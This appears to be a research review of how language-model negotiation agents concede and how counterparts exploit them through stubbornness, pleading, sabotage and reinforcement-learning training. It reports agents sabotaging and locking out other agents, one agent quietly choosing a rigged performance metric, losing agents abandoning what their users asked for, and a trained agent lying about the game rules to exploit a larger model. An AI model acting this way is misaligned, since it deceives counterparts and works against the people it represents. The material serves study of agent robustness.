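Each buyer's averages come from about 2,000 negotiations, so chance explains little of the difference between Flash and o3. But there are only five data points for judging whether quick concessions caused that difference. The models also differ in many other ways, and a generally more capable model may concede slowly and also argue better or judge the seller's position better. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 conceded at almost the same rate (0.51 and 0.53), yet Pro captured 11 percentage points more of the surplus, so something other than the rate must explain most of that gap.

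Part of the link between concession rates and surplus shares is arithmetic. If a buyer's bids rise faster, the bid that the seller eventually accepts will tend to be higher. The loss is still real, but the correlation gives little support to the claim that sellers treat quick concessions as a sign of willingness to pay and exploit them. o3 would have earned more from Flash than from the other buyers even if it had treated them all alike.

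The pattern also fails among sellers, where the fastest conceder earned the most and the slowest came second. The opening price explains at least some of this, so a concession rate means little without it. Suppose two sellers would each accept as little as 100. One opens and concedes like the average o3, asking for 304, then 192, then 141. The other follows the average Gemini 2.5 Pro, asking for 206, then 160, then 134. The first seller concedes faster but is still asking for more after two concessions, because it mostly gives up money it was never likely to get.

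Flash's results as a seller are harder to reconcile with the idea that it is simply deferential. It captured as much surplus as GPT-4.1 and closed nearly as many deals. Naming the first price helps any seller, which may have masked a weakness, but if Flash conceded whenever a counterpart pushed, it should have done badly in both roles.

Every agent's prompt included expert advice to open aggressively, use precise numbers, make smaller and smaller concessions, and be ready to walk away. Flash conceded quickly despite this advice, and the advice may partly explain o3's high openings. We therefore can't tell from the tournament how the models would bargain without such advice. A cleaner test would vary only one model's concession rate and keep the counterparts the same. The team also trained small models to negotiate, but the training changed several habits at once.

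### Sales below the limit

In 200 listings, any sale would break the buyer's or the seller's limit. These listings gave the clearest case of a strong counterpart causing a loss that other tests would miss. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its own limit in 23 of the 200 cases (11.5%). Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 3.5%, DeepSeek-V3 in 0.5% and o3 itself in none.

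GPT-4.1's average over all five buyers was only 2.3%, but the averages and the pairwise figures together imply that it made every one of these sales to o3. The same is true of both Gemini models. A tournament without o3 would have given all three a perfect record on these listings, even though each has a weakness that the right buyer can expose. The instruction to check the limit before every decision worked almost perfectly against the other buyers.

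It isn't clear how o3 got these sales. Bergemann and colleagues think its aggressive anchoring put weaker sellers under pressure. However, as a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Pro opened slightly lower relative to the asking price and never got a seller to go below its limit on these listings. Buyers could also add extras to an offer, which the scoring ignored, so some sellers may have accepted a low price because they thought an extra made up for it. Reading the transcripts of those 23 sales would probably settle the question.

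### Knowing what the other side wants

Cosentino and colleagues at Salesforce found that misreading the counterpart, one possible reason an agent gives ground, wasn't the main problem in their experiment. Two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, model, delivery date and warranty. The researchers randomly varied how much each side cared about each term, and in some conditions they gave one or both sides a ranked list of the other's priorities. They ran 100 negotiations per condition and read the agents' private reasoning as well as their offers.

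Informing only the seller helped the buyer, even though an informed seller should have been able to ask for a higher price in return for whatever the buyer wanted most. On a scale from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (the best possible deal), the buyer's average score rose from 0.65 to 0.72, while the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. The seller's loss is small enough to be chance, but the buyer's gain probably isn't. The buyer's gain was almost identical when the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1 (0.64 to 0.71), and the informed seller again gained nothing.

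The researchers compared each offer with the same agent's previous one, recording whether the agent moved towards something it believed its counterpart wanted and whether it also gained on its own priorities. The agent usually didn't gain on its own priorities. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got practically the same price as sellers who hadn't. The average difference was less than $1,000.

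Some of this apparent deference may have been obedience to the principal. The researchers' prompts told both agents that "making a deal is important" and, later in the talks, to converge on an agreement. The researchers also set each side's walk-away point at the worst contract it could sign, so almost any deal counted as better than none.

The prompt can't fully explain the sellers' softness. Both sides had the same general instructions, yet the Qwen buyers tended to hold back what they thought the seller wanted. The prompt also told informed agents never to give away for free something the counterpart valued, but informed sellers did it anyway. With DeepSeek-R1, buyers became accommodating too, so the sellers' softness is a more consistent finding than the buyers' withholding.

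In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the first price either side mentioned predicted the final price well, but the importance each side attached to price did not. This is weaker evidence of anchoring than the Kyoto experiment by Takenami and colleagues because nobody controlled the opening prices, so an agent that opened high may also have bargained harder afterwards.

The attempted remedy required agents to plan a trade before every offer, but agents could ask for something in return and still make no progress. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for $7,000 for its old car. The seller then offered free accessories if the old car's value went back down to $5,000. Each proposal was a sensible trade, but the seller's demand cancelled the buyer's. With the planning step, the share of failed talks among informed agents rose from 13% to 20%, although with 100 negotiations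 per condition this could be chance.

### Limits given away

Some agents announce their price limit, so the other side doesn't need to infer it. In *LLM Rationalis?*, four small OpenAI models negotiated the sale of a house against copies of themselves. The asking price was $240,000, the seller could accept as little as $225,000, and the buyer could pay up to $235,000. Sellers running on GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini often disclosed their minimum early, against their instructions.

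The human pairs in the comparison settled at a median of $230,000, the midpoint of the bargaining range. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000, which left the seller with none of the surplus. o4-mini's median was $226,300 and GPT-4.1-nano's was $228,500.

The researchers also studied the timing of concessions by fitting an S-shaped curve to each side's offers. From this they calculated an index of rigidity:

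1 − 1.32 / (|*a*| × *T*),

where *a* is the steepness of the curve and *T* is the number of rounds. The quantity 1.32/|*a*| is roughly the number of rounds that the steep part of the curve lasts. An index near 1 means that the agent held firm except for one brief burst of concessions, and an index near 0 means that it conceded steadily throughout. Human buyers scored 0.64, and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008 as a buyer, the flattest curve of all. The researchers thought this suggested "over-compliance".

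The outcome doesn't fit that description, because the GPT-4.1-mini buyers paid $225,000, the best price a buyer could get without breaking the seller's limit. A flat concession curve is a poor measure of deference because the index reflects when an agent concedes, not how much. A buyer that raises its offer in tiny, regular steps will score near 0 while conceding almost nothing. GPT-4o-mini's sellers had a slightly higher index than human sellers (0.74 against 0.72) and still sold at their minimum.

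The prompts may also have contributed to the low prices. The published buyer prompts give $225,000 as the target price, which is also the seller's minimum. Buyers typically opened at that price, and they could have done so without working out the seller's minimum. The sellers' acceptance of low prices can't be explained the same way, because their prompts presented $225,000 as a minimum and $240,000 as the asking price.

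In further tests, the researchers changed each side's bargaining position. One version put the buyer in a strong position, with several similar houses to choose from and no reason to hurry. When o4-mini buyers in this position had full details of the house and its neighbourhood, they paid a median of $235,000, the most they could pay, and conceded faster than in any other version. This looks more like a failure to understand how to use a strong position than like yielding to pressure, because buyers who were yielding to pressure should have conceded most when their position was weak.

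### Is training for agreeableness the cause?

The suspicion that training models to be agreeable makes them concede is based mostly on how fully trained models behave. For example, *LLM Rationalis?* suggests that "heavy post-training" could explain why o4-mini tends to build rapport when assertiveness might work better, but the study didn't vary the training to check.

Albayaydh and Zhao share the suspicion, but their main experiment doesn't settle the matter either. Two agents divided two goods, each worth twice as much to one agent as to the other. The total value was highest if each agent got the good it valued more. In free conversation, the deals made by two Llama models reached only about 75% to 76% of that maximum, and splitting both goods evenly yields exactly 75%. The models might have settled for an even split because they were agreeable or because they failed to notice the better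 trade. When the agents had to make offers in a fixed format, Llama 4 Scout reached about 83% with no change to its training.

The behaviour in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) is closer to what the theory predicts. A small model often conceded too much once its counterpart resisted. Further training on negotiation made it less likely to do this after a rejection, but that doesn't show how the model acquired the habit. Resistance alone was enough to make it concede, though it may have taken each refusal as evidence that its offer was unreasonable.

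Other results are evidence against a single trait of agreeableness. Flash was weak only as a buyer, and the Qwen agents accommodated only as sellers. When Takenami and colleagues assigned their buyers random personalities, the more agreeable ones were no more susceptible to anchors, though prompting a model to be agreeable isn't the same as training it to be. The gains from longer reasoning suggest that incompetence is at least part of the problem.

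*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. It covers 120 pairs of models, each consisting of a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and a version trained further to follow instructions and please human raters. Both versions predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in games such as bargaining. The base model predicted better in 213 of the 235 valid comparisons, and in 75 of 79 for bargaining, but the further-trained models were better at predicting decisions in the first round of a game. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the further training makes models expect people to behave as they ideally should, and so miss the retaliation and reciprocity that develop over several rounds.

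A negotiator with such expectations might underestimate a counterpart's response to its concessions. But Shapira and colleagues measured how well the models predict people, and a model can predict badly without conceding too much. The training they studied also includes far more than rewards for agreeableness.

A direct test would have both versions of a model bargain against the same counterparts and compare their concession rates. This would be hard to run because base models are bad at following a protocol. In the prediction study, they often failed to produce a usable answer when the prompt lacked a rigid format, and a negotiator has to make valid offers for up to ten rounds. It would be more practical to take a model that can already follow the protocol and train one copy to be more agreeable and another to be less so.

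## Opponents that refuse to move, plead or sabotage

Researchers can learn something about why an agent concedes by changing its counterpart, without retraining the agent. Some counterparts only repeat one bad offer, while others beg or insult. A saboteur prefers no deal, so no concession will get it to agree.

### One bad offer, repeated

Smithline and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested language-model negotiators against an opponent that refuses to move. In their game, two agents divide a pool of items that they value differently, and neither knows the other's values. Each agent also has an outside option, and delay shrinks the payoffs. The researchers entered nine agents, each a language model with a particular prompt, alongside agents trained by reinforcement learning and simple scripts that served as probes. One probe, Tough, offers its counterpart a single item of the type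 Tough values least and never improves the offer.

To respond well to Tough, an agent only has to compare the offer with its outside option. Suppose the pool holds three lamps, two chairs and a desk. Tough offers one lamp, worth 10 to the agent, and the agent's outside option is worth 35. The agent should take the outside option, preferably soon, since waiting costs money and Tough won't improve its offer. But agents built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 accepted offers below their outside option in roughly half of their turns against Tough. The version that reasons at length before answering did so in about a quarter.

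One transcript suggests that this apparent extreme deference is a counting error. The model miscounted its own holdings, so it accepted a deal worth less than walking away. If the agent in the example wrongly credits itself with the two chairs as well as the lamp, it values Tough's offer at 50, and accepting looks like the right decision.

Tough readily exposes such errors because its offers are so poor. An agent that misreads a fair counterpart's offer of 60 as 50 or 70 still accepts it and loses nothing, but one that overestimates Tough's offer as more than 35 accepts it and loses 25.

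A single transcript can't show how common the error was. Looking at mistaken refusals as well as mistaken acceptances could help show whether miscounting or deference caused it. An agent that miscounts should sometimes undervalue a good offer and turn it down, whereas a deferential agent's mistakes should nearly all be acceptances.

Newer models make the same kind of mistake, and reasoning helps them even more. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents voted on packages of five terms. Each agent knew its outside option, the score it would get without a deal. The table shows how often they agreed, and in how many of those agreements an agent accepted less than its outside option.

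| Model | Games with an agreement | Agreements below an outside option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 41.5% | 0% |

With reasoning, GPT-5.4 Mini agreed slightly less often, but the share of games that ended in a sound agreement rose from 32% to just over 81%. Reasoning lets the model add up its scores and reread its instructions, but probably doesn't make it less agreeable by nature, so the improvement suggests that many of the bad acceptances came from carelessness.

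If bookkeeping is the weak point, a counterpart can exploit it without applying pressure. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) describe a game in which GPT-4 offered GPT-3.5 a fair split of some money, and GPT-3.5 replied with an impossible exchange. While correcting the mistake twice, GPT-4 drifted into offering most of its money, and GPT-3.5 accepted. In another game, Claude 2.1 agreed to pay $10 for $30 although it had no money. GPT-3.5 was only confused, but Bianchi and colleagues point out that an adversary could talk nonsense on purpose. These models are obsolete, and nobody seems to have tried the attack on current ones.

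Even when its arithmetic was right, GPT-4 also tended to make its next offer close to the average of the last two offers, its own and the counterpart's. This habit rewards a counterpart that refuses to move. Two agents that both split the difference end up near the middle, but if a buyer bids 20 and the seller stays at 100, the buyer goes to 60, then 80, 90 and 95. The gap halves every time, and the buyer keeps conceding unless it reaches its own limit.

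GPT-4 applied this habit even where it made no sense. Bianchi and colleagues gave some buyers a limit about ten times the seller's cost, so the seller's first price was already a bargain. Without any pressure to pay more, the buyer countered above the asking price in 41% of those games, compared with 11% for ordinary buyers. Telling the buyer to be self-interested made no significant difference, which suggests that the overbidding came from a poor grasp of bargaining rather than deference to the seller.

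### What refusing to move costs

Tough succeeded against Claude Sonnet 3.7 but negotiated poorly overall, with a regret of 49.5 compared with 0.84 for OpenAI's o3-mini. Like Hard in the payoff table, Tough does well only against counterparts that give in, and it evidently lost far more from refusals than it gained from easy wins.

o3-mini was also the most generous agent in the study, so giving a lot away doesn't by itself make an agent exploitable. In this game an agent can be generous cheaply because the two sides value items differently. Suppose the lamps are worth 10 each to the agent and 25 each to its counterpart. Giving away all three costs the agent 30 and gains the counterpart 75, and the agent can keep the desk and chairs. An agent that does this and still refuses Tough's single lamp is cooperative without being deferential.

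Smithline and colleagues also measured the total gain from each deal and whether either side would have preferred the other's share. o3-mini and GPT-4o struck the best balance between total gain and fairness and were the least exploitable agents. The Tough opponent exposed weaknesses in Google's Gemini models as well as in Claude.

No provider's models were the best choice against every opponent. The best responses formed a cycle among the providers, so picking the best response to each agent in turn eventually leads back to the first. An agent that a firm picks because it did well against one provider's models may do badly against another's.

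Agents made fewer blatant mistakes when their prompts included more strategic advice. Some of the losses to Tough therefore reflect a poor prompt, which a principal can fix without changing the model. This doesn't settle whether the mistakes came from deference or confusion, since a reminder to compare each offer with the outside option would help with both.

An agent can also be rigid by accident. In one TERMS-Bench negotiation, GPT-4o-mini was selling an item for which it could accept as little as 30.9, and the simulated buyer could pay up to 51.6. GPT-4o-mini opened at 90, rejected the buyer's first counter-offer and ended the talks, saying that it couldn't go below its minimum. The two sides therefore missed out on a possible surplus of 20.7. Behaviour like this helps explain GPT-4o-mini's low deal rate.

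The researchers sorted the 13 models in that benchmark into types by how they finished negotiations, and no model changed type across the simulator's six families of counterparts. If real negotiations are similar, a counterpart that has negotiated with a model once can roughly predict what it will do next time, which makes any weakness easier to exploit.

### Begging, insults and anger

In 2024, Bianchi and colleagues found that an agent could gain by pretending to be desperate. They tested this on NegotiationArena, a platform with three games. In the first, two agents trade resources. In the second, one agent holds $100, and both get nothing unless they agree on how to split it. The third is a sale in which the seller's cost is 40 and the buyer's limit is 60.

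GPT-4 played both sides, with 80 games per pairing. The first player always had ordinary instructions. The second had either ordinary instructions or one of two personas. The desperate persona was told, "You must fake being desperate. Supplicate and beg to get more resources." The cunning persona was told to humiliate and insult the opponent. Both personas raised average payoffs, and feigned desperation raised them by about 20%.

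The insults were riskier. When dividing the $100, an ordinary second player never got more than half. The cunning one came out ahead in 82% of games that didn't end in a tie, but its average payoff was only about $49, much the same as the ordinary player's. Failed talks, which leave both players with nothing, count as ties. If the cunning player averaged $65 from the deals it made, about a quarter of its talks must have failed.

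The 20% gain is weaker evidence of emotional influence than it looks, because both personas told the agent to get more than it otherwise would, while the ordinary goal when dividing the $100 was only to negotiate a split. The desperate agent may have gained because it asked for more, with the begging adding little. Telling an agent to ask for more in a neutral tone would have separated the two effects. TERMS-Bench came closer to isolating tone and found that it had only a small effect.

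Pleading may also work because the counterpart takes it as evidence of a price limit. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), models with assigned personalities bought and sold goods. In the published reasoning, one agent dismissed an emotional appeal as "a negotiation tactic" and planned to answer with a low offer. In another passage, an agent considered pushing the counterpart further but decided against it because the counterpart's emotional state suggested "this is truly their bottom line". That decision didn't necessarily reflect kindness, and a language model can easily fake distress.

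The evolved sellers in *EvoEmo* also relied on claims that a buyer couldn't easily check. They threatened to raise the price if the buyer didn't commit within five rounds, or said that a good price was only for "immediate decision-makers". Some lied about the condition of the product or the demand for it. A buyer that stays calm will still overpay if it believes these claims.

A much larger test in August 2026 found that most emotions hurt the agent that displayed them. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) assigned one of five emotions, or none, to each buyer and seller. They ran every combination on 350 products with five models, three times each, at two budget levels, for a total of 378,000 negotiations. The table shows the results by the buyer's emotion. The last column multiplies the other two to give a rough average discount, assuming a buyer that fails to make a deal pays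 full price elsewhere.

| Buyer's emotion | Deal rate | Discount in completed deals | Discount over all negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 28.9% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| None | 15.3% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| Surprise | 13.1% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| Sadness | 6.3% | 10.0% | 0.6% |
| Fear | 3.5% | 17.4% | 0.6% |
| Anger | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |

The deal rates look low partly because in half of the negotiations the buyer's budget was 20% below the seller's cost, so no price could suit both sides. Fearful buyers got the largest discounts but made very few deals. A buyer that refuses nearly everything tends to accept only the best prices, so the discounts don't show that fear made sellers concede more.

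Sellers lowered their prices almost three times as fast per round with angry buyers as with happy ones, but 87% of the angry buyers' negotiations ended in rejection. The sellers may have given in to anger and the buyers failed to take advantage. The difference may also come from the length of the talks, which lasted about 6 rounds with angry buyers and nearly 14 with happy ones. If sellers make their biggest cuts early, shorter talks will show a faster average decline whatever the buyer's mood.

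The design also makes the emotional agent less dangerous than a real adversary. The instruction to be angry affected the buyer's decisions as well as its language, because it told the agent to respond firmly. (A version of the prompt that only named the emotion gave similar deal rates.) A competent manipulator would show anger until the price fell and then accept. *EmoDistill* (2026) aims at this more selective skill by training agents to choose an emotion for the current state of the talks and turn it into a specific bargaining move.

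Luca and colleagues used models that were already old in 2026, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and each model negotiated only with itself. Their study is good evidence that a crude emotional persona is a bad strategy for these models, but weaker evidence about whether a current agent would pay a skilled manipulator more.

### Greedy parties and saboteurs in groups

Either side can sabotage a two-party negotiation by refusing to agree, but a saboteur in a larger group usually needs help. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts a role-play exercise used to teach negotiation. A company wants to build something, such as an airport, and a ministry provides the budget. Four other parties, including environmentalists and a labour union, want different versions of the project or want to limit it.

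The six parties negotiate over five issues, which combine into 720 possible packages. Each party has secret scores for the options, up to a total of 100, and a minimum total it will accept. A package passes if it meets the minimums of the company, the ministry and at least three of the others. Only 55 packages pass, and 12 of those meet all six minimums. The agents take turns for 24 rounds, and then the company proposes the final package.

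The researchers turned ordinary agents into greedy ones or saboteurs using instructions alone. A greedy agent tries to maximise its own score but still wants a deal. A saboteur gets more than 100 points if the talks fail, so it prefers failure to any package. The researchers suggested that it isolate one party by backing packages that this party will oppose but others might support. In some games the researchers named the target, and in others the saboteur chose one. The other agents didn't know about any of this.

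In *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026), Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B. The table shows the percentage of games that ended with a passing package.

| Behaviour | GPT-4 (original) | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compromising | 81 | 55 | 85 |
| Greedy company | 27 | 45 | 50 |
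| Greedy environmentalists | 57 | 80 | 95 |
| Two greedy allies of the company | 65 | 95 | 75 |
| All greedy | 26 | 50 | 15 |
| Saboteur, own choice of target | 63 | 90 | 85 |
| Saboteur, assigned target | 58 | 70 | 85 |

The clearest result is that a greedy company prevents many deals, at least with GPT-4 and Qwen. The company has a veto and makes the final proposal, so the others can't reach a deal without its consent. GPT-4o mini's drop from 55% to 45% could easily be chance, since each variant had only 20 games.

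The saboteur did less harm. The drop in GPT-4's success rate from 81% to 63% could also be due to chance, and neither model in the reproduction reached agreement less often with a saboteur present. GPT-4o mini's groups succeeded far more often with one. In the original study, GPT-3.5 did at least as much damage through incompetence alone. Success fell to 50% when it played the company in a group that was otherwise all GPT-4.

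Carrasco Pollo and colleagues report confirming the original claim that greedy and adversarial agents hurt the group. Their figures support this better for individual parties' scores than for the rate of agreement. Greedy environmentalists scored higher than cooperative ones, and the labour union scored lower when it was the saboteur's assigned target.

The researchers were surprised that greedy environmentalists increased agreement. They suggest that one stubborn party makes the others concede earlier or form broader coalitions. If so, a higher agreement rate may indicate exploitation, because the talks succeed when the others give the greedy party what it wants. In the original GPT-4 games, too, the final package sometimes rewarded the greedy party at the expense of the others or the company.

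Following the majority gave the GPT-4 agents some protection against a saboteur, but it may also help a saboteur whose preferences other parties share. When the saboteur's proposals were plainly unpopular, the other agents often ignored them and backed packages that more parties could accept. The saboteur did better when it attacked a specific party, especially if its own preferences matched those of the company and the ministry. A majority then formed on the saboteur's side, and the target got a worse deal.

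### Why the model comparisons were unfair

The reproduction casts more doubt on using the benchmark to rank models, partly because results depend on the prompt. GPT-4's success had ranged from 15% to 81% depending on which reasoning steps the prompt required, and Abdelnabi and colleagues tested other models with the version that worked best for GPT-4. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tried all 16 combinations of four steps. GPT-4o mini's success ranged from 5% to 65% and was highest when the prompt required none of the steps, while Qwen2.5-72B's stayed between 80% and 95%. Depending on the prompt, the gap between these two models could range from 20 to 85 points.

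Results also depend on the game. Mistral-Small succeeded in 80% of the original games but in none of the games in the third new scenario, where GPT-4 had succeeded 86% of the time. Which games are hard varies by model, so they can't be ranked on a single scale of difficulty.

The original study reported how often models leaked their secret scores, but a software error affected this measure. When a model left out the tags around its public answer, the program showed its private notes to everyone. This error caused most of the leaks that Carrasco Pollo and colleagues saw in their own runs. The evaluation also made success easier by relaxing the company's minimum by 10 points and allowing an earlier valid proposal to replace an invalid final one.

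In a simple script, each party in turn adjusts the last package, one issue at a time, until it meets that party's minimum. The script succeeded in 63% of the original games, compared with 55% for GPT-4o mini. A high success rate therefore doesn't prove skilled negotiation. Comparisons that keep the model, prompt and game the same, such as those with and without a greedy company, are much more reliable.

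### Knowing who the saboteur is

Agents that meet repeatedly have a chance to learn who is obstructing them. In the main experiments by Sarker and colleagues, the same five parties negotiate one project after another, and one of them secretly wants every negotiation to fail. A package needs four of the five votes, so the saboteur can block it only if an honest party also votes against it. The saboteur's refusals can pass for those of an honest but demanding negotiator.

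After each game, the agents privately rate how much they trust each other. They carry only these ratings into the next game, not the transcripts. In one version, the model counts each party's good and bad acts, such as making a compromise or reversing an endorsement without explanation. A formula turns the totals into a trust rating:

(*g* + 1) / (*g* + *b* + 2),

where *g* is the weight of good evidence, *b* is the weight of bad evidence, and older evidence gradually counts for less. A party with no record gets 50%. With *g* = 1 and *b* = 3, the rating falls to 33%.

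The agents identified the saboteur within a few games, but the ratings alone didn't significantly improve outcomes. Agreement rose only when the instructions explained how to use the ratings, and then by up to 23 percentage points. This matches what Cosentino and colleagues found when they told agents the other side's preferences.

Sarker and colleagues call the shortfall the trust–agreement gap and define it as the difference between the agreement rate a model reaches and the highest rate it could reach, given its trust ratings, under the best possible instructions. Nobody can test every instruction, but if one raises the agreement rate, the gap is at least as large as that increase. The measure counts agreements regardless of their terms, so it needs a separate check that the agents aren't accepting deals worse than their outside options.

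### Agreeing to a rigged contest

An agent can also benefit from the others' compliance by getting them to accept a procedure that favours it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model, at first unaware of each other, each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different language. With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging each other's work. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out. In other runs, all but one agent gave up, and the remaining one got its way.

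Claude Mythos 5 was much better at making peace, and 98% of its 120 runs ended in a truce. In several runs, the agents agreed to let a performance contest decide which language to use. One agent, working in Rust, looked for measures that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust. In its private reasoning, it warned itself not to be "seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents handed over the program, abandoning what their own users had asked for.

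The losers weren't strictly deferential, because they were keeping an agreement and got an end to the conflict in return. Their mistake came earlier, when they let the agent that stood to gain most set the terms of the contest. They could have asked for measures that suited their own languages, or left the choice to the people who had given them conflicting instructions.

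## Opponents trained to exploit, and reciprocity as a defence

Researchers wrote the plans that Tough and the saboteurs followed. An opponent trained with reinforcement learning can find its own plan by playing the same target repeatedly, as training makes the moves that scored well more likely. Piche and colleagues trained such opponents against two language models, and both models did worse. They also trained an agent to reciprocate, hoping that these opponents would gain more by cooperating with it than by exploiting it.

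### Trust-and-Split

Their main game, Trust-and-Split, has ten rounds with ten coins to divide in each. At the start of a round, each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands always differ. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other player values each at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both simultaneously state how many coins they want to keep. If the requests exceed ten coins, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. Both players then see each other's hand and request before the next round, so they can tell whether the other lied.

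The players do best jointly if they are honest about their hands and give every coin to the player who values them more. That player gets 100 points and the other gets none, but each has the winning hand about half the time, so both average 50 points per round. If both always ask for all ten coins, they get five each, which are worth 50 points to one player and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5.

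Piche and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B in three ways, with eight runs for each. Greedy agents learned to maximise their own score, and cooperators the sum of both players' scores. The rest learned through Advantage Alignment, a method that encourages reciprocity. The table shows the average points per round that each row's agent earned.

| | Against a cooperator | Against a greedy agent | Against an Advantage Alignment agent |
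|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | 49.9 | 17.5 | 37.1 |
| **Greedy agent** | 50.6 | 27.5 | 30.0 |
| **Advantage Alignment agent** | 44.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 |

A cooperator loses 32.4 points a round when its counterpart is greedy instead of cooperative, but the greedy counterpart gains only 0.7. The gain is small because greed changes the outcome only when the greedy player has the losing hand, and each coin is then worth just 1 point to it. Even this small gain makes greed the best response to the cooperator's policy, which exposes the cooperator to the much larger loss.

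The cooperators also did worse than their generosity alone explains. A player that always asks for all ten coins when it has the winning hand can't average less than about 25, whatever its counterpart does. The cooperators averaged 17.5, so they must sometimes have asked for less with that hand. The greedy agents may have persuaded them to, but the averages can't confirm this.

### Why ordinary training leads to greed

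Suppose two agents are following the best joint plan, and the one with the losing hand tries asking for all ten coins. It gets five coins, worth 5 points, instead of nothing. Its counterpart loses 50 points, but that loss doesn't affect the first agent's score, so training makes the greedy request more likely. The counterpart learns the same thing in rounds when it has the losing hand. Averaged over all rounds, each agent gains 2.5 points from its own greedy requests and loses 25 from the other's.

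Retaliation could make greed unprofitable. But an ordinary learner treats its counterpart as a fixed part of the environment, so it doesn't account for how its own behaviour will change what the counterpart learns. If neither agent retaliates reliably at the start, neither has much incentive to learn restraint.

Piche and colleagues found this drift towards greed in every model family they trained: Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. They also found it in two other games. One was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the moves renamed A and B so that the models wouldn't recognise it. In the other, Split No-Comm, players divided hats, books and balls without sending messages, and both players' values were public. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models initially did better than constant defectors, then drifted towards defection. Further training on their own scores removed whatever cooperative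 habits the models had acquired from their developers' training.

In Trust-and-Split, these agents usually told the truth about their hands but still asked for every coin, so honest messages did not indicate that an agent would divide the coins fairly.

Training an agent for its own profit can still be useful. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a buyer trained this way kept a positive surplus against sellers that begged or insulted it.

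### An opponent that learned to lie

The most direct test of exploitability trained a Qwen2.5-7B agent against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model that stayed fixed. The smaller model did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit the larger one, and the gap in their scores then widened. The results are averaged over three runs.

The learner's method included misstating the rules. In one example, GPT-OSS-120B had rock and the learner had scissors. The learner claimed that scissors beat rock, and that it therefore valued the coins more and GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim. If it then asked for no coins, it gave up 100 points so that the learner could gain 10.

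The learner lied without being told to, because the false claim earned points and training reinforced it. Agents that trained against copies of themselves mostly stayed honest about their hands, perhaps because lying gains nothing against a counterpart that asks for all ten coins whatever it is told. If so, whether an agent learns to deceive depends partly on how readily its training opponents believe it.

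GPT-OSS-120B could have caught this lie without outside information. In the printed example, its reasoning covered the arithmetic but not whether the counterpart was deceiving it. The model could have been deferring to a confident claim or just being careless, since the researchers ran it at low reasoning effort. In Sarker and colleagues' voting game, reasoning prevented most of GPT-5.4 Mini's bad acceptances, so more effort might also help here, though a trained opponent could then search for a different weakness.

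A similar run against GPT-5 nano, also at low reasoning effort, began to show exploitation after about 150 steps. This was only one run, so it is weak evidence about how reliably the attack works on that model.

The attack was cheap. Each run took about 56 hours on a single H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, and the run against GPT-5 nano also cost about $300 in usage fees. An attacker needs only to play many games against the target, without access to its internal workings. If a firm uses a publicly available model to negotiate, its counterparts can practise on the same model in private.

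### Learning that anticipates learning

The idea behind Advantage Alignment goes back to Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, which introduced a method called LOLA. An ordinary learner adjusts its strategy to improve its score against the counterpart's current strategy. LOLA also considers how the counterpart will learn from the next games. If *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the settings that determine the two players' strategies and *V*₁ is the first player's expected score, then LOLA tries to increase

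*V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂ + Δ*θ*₂),

where Δ*θ*₂ is the change that the counterpart would make if it took one ordinary learning step. This change depends on how the first player behaves. If the first player punishes defection, the counterpart's next step will be towards cooperation, and LOLA counts that as a benefit of punishing. Researchers call this opponent shaping.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with about 21% for pairs of ordinary learners. On a scale where mutual cooperation scores −1 per round and mutual defection −2, the LOLA agents averaged about −1.04 each and the ordinary learners −1.99. When a LOLA agent played an ordinary learner, LOLA got −1.28 and the ordinary learner −1.54. The ordinary learner scored lower than LOLA, but higher than it would have against another ordinary learner.

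Foerster and colleagues warned that other methods might exploit LOLA. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, trained an agent to consider many of its counterpart's future learning steps instead of just the next few. The agent learned to exploit LOLA. Against ordinary learners, it discovered extortion, a strategy that rewards the counterpart for cooperating but takes most of the benefit. An extortioner might ensure that it gains three points above the mutual-defection score for every one its counterpart gains. The counterpart would lose its small gain if it retaliated, so it will cooperate if it only looks for its best response.

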